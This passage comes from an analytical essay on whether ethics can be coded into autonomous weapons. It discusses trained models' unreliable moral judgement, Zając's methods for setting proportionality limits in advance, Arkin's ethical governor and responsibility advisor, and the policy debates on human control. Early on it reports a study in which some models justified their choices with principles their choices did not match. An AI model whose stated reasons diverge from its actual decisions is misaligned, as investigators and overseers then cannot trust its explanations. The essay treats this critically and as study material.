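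These results show that the models were unreliable, but not that training can never produce moral judgement. The models answered without reasoning first, and the order of options affects people too. GPT-5.2 gave consistent results in three of its six sets, while three of the other models were consistent in none, so it seems that better models could reduce this weakness.

A model's explanations are also weak evidence of competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always justified their choices in the language of high moral principle, but that some models' choices didn't match their justifications. An investigator therefore couldn't rely on a trained robot's explanation of a strike as they could on the governor's record of which rule had blocked one.

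Finally, moral judgement may require more than accuracy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. This argument applies to trained models, but it doesn't depend on whether morality can be written as rules. It is much the same as the objection that a robot can't act for the right reasons.

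### Cases unlike the training examples

Bellaby calls a learning machine's answer to a new case a "best guess", which becomes less reliable the more the case differs from the training examples. For example, if every surrendering soldier in the training pictures holds a white cloth, the program may learn to look for the cloth and fire on soldiers who only raise their hands. If the test pictures had the same gap, the designers wouldn't notice the problem.

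High test scores can hide this weakness. Suppose a model is right in 98 percent of ordinary cases and 50 percent of unusual ones. If only 1 percent of the test cases are unusual, it scores 97.5 percent. In a war where 30 percent of cases are unusual, it would be right 83.6 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 for the quality of its tactics in wars between states, but 0.75 in "hybrid" conflicts, where it is harder to tell who is fighting. They think the gap is probably because the training texts cover conventional wars better. This explanation is plausible, but hybrid conflicts are probably harder for human officers too.

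Missing and conflicting information also caused problems. Claude's overall tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.52 when the researchers removed 60 percent of the information in each scenario, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent with contradictory reports. The models' answers didn't reliably become more cautious or include requests for clarification. They were often based on one report and not the other, or on a comparison of the number of troops on each side. Arkin's governor holds fire when no order requires an attack, but a trained model has no such default unless its designers add one.

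### Whose judgements the machine copies

A programmer who encodes double effect has to choose a value for γ, and anyone with the code can read that value. Training a model on examples involves similar choices, but they are much harder to see because they are spread across thousands of verdicts. If the people labelling the cases are utilitarians, the model will probably learn to approve the attack on the enemy commander's relatives, even if nobody mentions utilitarianism.

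Military records, an obvious source of examples, contain the army's past mistakes. Bellaby describes "signature strikes", in which the United States has attacked people without knowing who they were, because their behaviour matched a pattern it linked to militants. A program trained on records of these strikes would learn what analysts found suspicious. If the army recorded everyone killed as a militant unless somebody proved otherwise, the program would treat many mistaken strikes as correct, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Bellaby warns that such a program can also make its developers' biases look neutral and scientific.

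Collecting judgements from more kinds of people could reduce this bias. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) suggests that a model could learn from a wider range of social and ethical circumstances than any one person encounters, but accepts that an AI with no knowledge from outside our society could not be a meaningful impartial spectator. For a weapon, the training examples would have to include judgements from people who live where the army plans to use it, and few armies are likely to collect those.

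People would still disagree, and the designer would have to decide how to handle their disagreement. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) discusses Delphi, a program that learned from many people's moral judgements. It quotes critics who point out that the average judgement often reflects the majority view and "is not inherently correct". Suppose 60 percent of officers would bomb the soldiers on the bridge and 40 percent would refuse because of the people in the apartment building. A model that always gave the most common answer would bomb every time. One that copied the officers' proportions would bomb 60 percent of the time, so whether the residents were in danger would depend on chance.

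Even the language of the instructions can change which moral ideas appear in a model's answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers asked Claude models about launching nuclear weapons, in prompts that didn't mention morality. When its side was desperate, Claude Opus used a Japanese term for moral duty in 37 percent of the Japanese runs, but the word "moral" in only 3 percent of the English ones. An army that tested its robot in one language and gave it orders in another couldn't assume that the test results would still apply, although different words don't necessarily lead to different decisions.

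Armies may also get models trained on different principles from the published ones. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and that the company told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Tests of the public models might then reveal little about the military ones.

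## Limiting the robot's task and leaving moral judgement to people

Rules and training are both meant to let the robot judge for itself. An army could instead have people make the moral judgements before launch. Zając thinks no software short of human-level intelligence can decide whether civilian harm is excessive. He adds that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, because their programmers and commanders do. He therefore asks which proportionality judgements people can make for a weapon ahead of time, and how long those judgements stay valid.

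### Three ways to judge in advance

Zając describes three methods, all of which still rely on the robot to identify its targets.

| Method | What people decide | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas without civilians | Where and for how long the robot may attack | The commander who sends it | Before launch |
| Limits for chosen targets | How many civilian deaths would be excessive for one target | A general for the most important targets, a colonel or major for others | Hours before the strike, or perhaps a day |
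| Values for types of equipment | How many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying any tank, say, in one sector | Commanders and their staff, with lawyers and ethicists | Every few days |

A robot that fights only where there are no civilians never has to weigh their lives. Zając thinks such robots could carry out most attacks at sea, almost all attacks in the air and some on land, for example in deserts, polar regions and fortified zones. One critic calls such a restricted weapon pointlessly expensive, but Zając replies that military planners care most about controlling the air and the sea. A single jet could also fly itself in empty airspace and carry a pilot for complex ground attacks.

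This robot has no set limit on acceptable harm, so if civilians enter the area after launch, it has to notice the fishing boat or the refugees and hold fire, unless the commander chose an operating period too short for anyone to arrive. Civilians can also be present in airspace that seems clear of them. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* misidentified an airliner and shot it down, and a method for judging proportionality can't prevent such mistakes.

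When the limit is set for a chosen target, the commander judges how much the target matters, and the robot only estimates the deaths and compares that number with the limit. Zając sees no moral difference between this robot and a pilot who attacks under a limit set by somebody else. The commander's judgement has an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour. If the robot is out of contact when that happens, it attacks under the old limit.

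If a commander assigns a value to each type of equipment, a robot can hunt for targets that nobody has picked out individually. The value of a tank reflects only the gain from the enemy having one fewer. A particular tank may be worth much more, for example because it blocks an offensive, but the robot can't determine this and treats the extra value as zero. Zając therefore expects the robot to be more cautious than a human crew.

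The robot would be less cautious than a crew if the tank were worth less than usual, perhaps because it was a wreck or its unit was about to surrender. Zając wants commanders to allow for such errors when they set the value. For example, if a working tank justified five deaths at most, and a fifth of the tanks the robot attacked were wrecks, the commander could lower the limit to four. That would correct the average, but the robot could still kill four people to destroy a wreck.

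If the link to the robot is too weak for video but can carry short messages, the robot could send its estimate of the deaths and let the commander decide. The commander would then be judging the current situation, but would depend on the robot's description of it.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that putting a "price tag" on each type of target reduces proportionality to a matter of numbers. He quotes the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, who says nobody can state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that no exact figure is defensible, but he thinks reasonable people would nearly always call 100 civilian deaths excessive for one tank and would usually accept one death. He also compares the values assigned to targets to the formulas specialists wrote for distributing COVID vaccines, a decision nobody wanted to leave to a local doctor's intuition.

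This answers the objection that any number would be arbitrary, but it lets the commander choose almost anything between one and 100. The vaccine comparison is also weak, because everyone in a vaccine queue can benefit from a fair formula, while the people living near a tank can only be harmed.

All of these methods still require code with moral content. A limit of four deaths is a moral judgement expressed as a number. The programmer doesn't have to encode the reasoning behind that judgement, so nobody needs to settle which ethical theory the robot should follow. But the robot also can't tell when the reasoning no longer applies.

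### A limit that has gone out of date

Suppose enemy soldiers in an apartment building control a road that a relief column needs. At 6:00 a colonel estimates that destroying their position would save 20 soldiers in the column, and sets a limit of eight civilian deaths. The robot takes off at 6:30 and loses contact. At 7:00 the column takes another road, so destroying the position would now save almost nobody. At 7:30 the robot arrives, estimates that the strike will kill six civilians, and attacks because six is below the limit.

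The robot's estimate was right and it obeyed its limit, but six people died for almost nothing. The colonel had accepted eight deaths only because the strike would save 20 soldiers, and the robot's instructions included the limit but not this reason.

One remedy is to lower the limit over time. If there is a 20 percent chance each hour that the position stops mattering, the expected gain falls by a fifth every hour, and the limit could fall at the same rate. After an hour and a half, a limit of 8 deaths would be 8 × 0.8^1.5 ≈ 5.7, so the robot would hold fire. For a rail link with a 0.1 percent chance per hour of becoming unimportant, the limit would still be 7.8 after a day.

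Somebody would have to estimate those chances, and holding fire would have serious consequences if the column had kept to its original road. A shrinking limit also wouldn't be enough if the enemy soldiers had left the building, because it would then normally be a civilian object, which the robot must not attack at all. The robot would therefore have to check that the soldiers were still there.

Zając argues that a robot acting on outdated orders is no different from a pilot or submarine crew whom headquarters can't reach, and no more criminal. This seems fair about blame, but a pilot might see the column on the other road and call off the strike. Zając would give robots roughly the same time limits as pilots, but the pilot's ability to call off the strike is a reason to give robots shorter ones.

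### Arkin's responsibility advisor

If people make the judgements, an investigator needs to know who made them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor" that works alongside the ethical governor. Before a mission, the operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military ID number and date of last training, and a server checks them.
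2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The advisor explains each order to attack in plain language, with news reports of related cases, and the operator accepts the orders one by one.
4. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

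The design also holds the people who write the rules responsible for them, along with those who translate the rules into code.

During the mission, one operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. Permitting an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The software shows the operator every rule that the attack would break, and the operator has to check off each one. The software then records the override and notifies lawyers and higher authorities, including international ones. Arkin and colleagues intend this override for situations like Walzer's supreme emergency. But they generally advise against using it and think it may be wiser to leave it out, so that people could only override the robot to make it hold fire.

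The override logic they describe is dangerously flawed because it reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack, and the operator sees a child and overrides it. If the governor then detects the child and changes its decision to "do not fire", the override reverses that as well, and the robot can fire. The rule requiring two people might prevent this, but only if the software checks it again whenever the governor changes its decision. A separate stop command that always means "do not fire" would be safer.

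Arkin and colleagues tested a partial version of the advisor with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. It displayed the right rules in two scenarios, the Taliban funeral and a case based on a video in which a helicopter pilot was told to kill a wounded man. They had not yet found out whether soldiers who used the advisor would obey the law more often.

The advisor would be useful after the strike on the apartment building. The design requires an explanation of why an attack is necessary, so the record could show that the limit depended on the column using that road. But a typed name is weak evidence that somebody understood what they were accepting, because people often agree to terms they haven't read.

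### Responsibility without control

Robert Sparrow argues that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues think having people explicitly accept responsibility solves this problem. They also keep opaque machine learning out of the ethical software, so that operators can inspect the rules they are accepting responsibility for.

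Bellaby agrees that people remain responsible, but sees this as an argument against the weapons. A robot can't be blamed, because it can't question or reject its basic instructions. But training widens the gap between what people tell the robot to do and what it does. Commanders and politicians would therefore be fully responsible for killings that they could neither control nor reasonably predict. Bellaby thinks they would have to be punished for an unjustified killing as if they had done it themselves.

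Bellaby assigns blame by asking who had a duty of care, who knew or should have known the likely results, and whose actions helped cause the harm. Programmers who do their job well bear a little responsibility. The soldier who presses the launch button bears almost none, because refusing would hardly change what the robot does. Commanders and policymakers bear the most, and their responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. Arkin's advisor fits this ranking badly, because the operator is the person named at the end and no minister has to sign.

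The best reply is that commanders still control whether to launch the robot, where, and for how long. They may also be able to predict how often it will go wrong, even if they can't predict when. If a robot picks the wrong target in 1 percent of attacks, a commander who orders 100 attacks chooses to take a 63 percent risk that it will pick at least one wrong target.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly argue that machines can take over a person's tasks but never the responsibility, which can only move to other people. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, give a legal version of the reply. In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if someone could foresee the kind of harm, even if not exactly how it would happen. A machine's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk,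 so it doesn't excuse the people who deploy the machine.

That works better for compensation than for punishment. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, such as recklessness. If a commander tested a robot carefully and it still killed a family, there might be nobody to convict. The same is true of many soldiers' mistakes, so this is a weak reason to ban the robot. Bellaby's standard is too harsh for that commander, but about right for one who used the robot without knowing how often it failed.

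Blycha and colleagues propose registering every autonomous system, weapons included, to an identified person or organisation. While the system ran, software would check its actions against its legal authority, which could be revoked. This would make it easier to find the person responsible, but it would bring back the problem of putting law into code.

### What governments require

The January 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some defensive systems and allows waivers for urgent military need. The weapons must also keep to the area and period the commander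 intended, or else stop or request instructions. An army could probably satisfy these requirements with any of Zając's methods.

The directive's wording is in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

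Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article but carries out similar reviews under its own policy. In these reviews, people judge the weapon and its expected uses rather than each attack. The article doesn't require ethical software, but if a weapon relied on something like Arkin's governor to comply with the law, the reviewers would have to test it. Wood and Rebera warn that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may replace a version before anyone has fully reviewed it.

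The ICRC wants much tighter limits. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require that people be able to intervene. This resembles Zając's first method, but it would rule out using his values for equipment in a town. The robot's code would have to enforce limits of time and place, but would not have to weigh lives.

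The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to launch treaty negotiations at a UN conference in Geneva that November. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

The conference didn't agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both the United States and Russia. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. As of December 2026, the talks have created no new legal duty to keep a human in control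 or to encode ethics. On November 24, days after the talks ended, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

### Whether supervisors can still judge

A requirement for human judgement achieves little if the human has no time to judge. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. Its operators were in control, but they had about a minute to decide and relied mostly on that classification.

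Wood and Rebera list reasons why a supervisor may be unable to step in. The supervisor may not understand the system, may not see every stage of its work, or may be too slow. People also suffer from automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Opacity makes these problems worse. If a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, someone reviewing the video can catch the mistake, but nobody can do so if the system controls a weapon beyond radio range.

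They propose treating judgement as a limited resource, which fatigue and stress use up. A commander should consider using an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement for her other decisions, and if neither colleagues nor more predictable software could help. In their example, she can manage an attack on one front but not on two. If a second front opens, she might let a system sort intelligence or fire at incoming missiles and drones, while she makes the other decisions herself.

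Wood and Rebera argue for this rule but do not test it experimentally. In practice, it depends on the commander noticing that her judgement is failing, which is hardest when she is exhausted. Wood and Rebera answer that she needs honesty and the courage to admit her limits, and that superiors should keep opaque systems away from commanders who lack these qualities. But her superiors may be just as tired. The rule also means that armies would turn to opaque weapons in their fastest and most confusing battles, when supervision is hardest.

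Wood and Rebera also hope that operators can get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, and learn to sense when it is near its limits. This is plausible for a system that stays the same for years, but if developers replace it every few weeks, the operator has to keep starting again.

Supervision is more realistic when people choose targets from a list before a strike, but speed still matters. On the first day of the war on Iran, there were about 1,000 targets, so 20 reviewers working 12 hours each would have had about 14 minutes per target. A reviewer who thought to look might have found the Minab school's website in that time.

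An army could protect that time by limiting how many targets the software may propose. Four reviewers who needed 15 minutes per target could handle 16 an hour. Such a limit wouldn't work against incoming missiles, and it would give up much of the speed that makes such software attractive.
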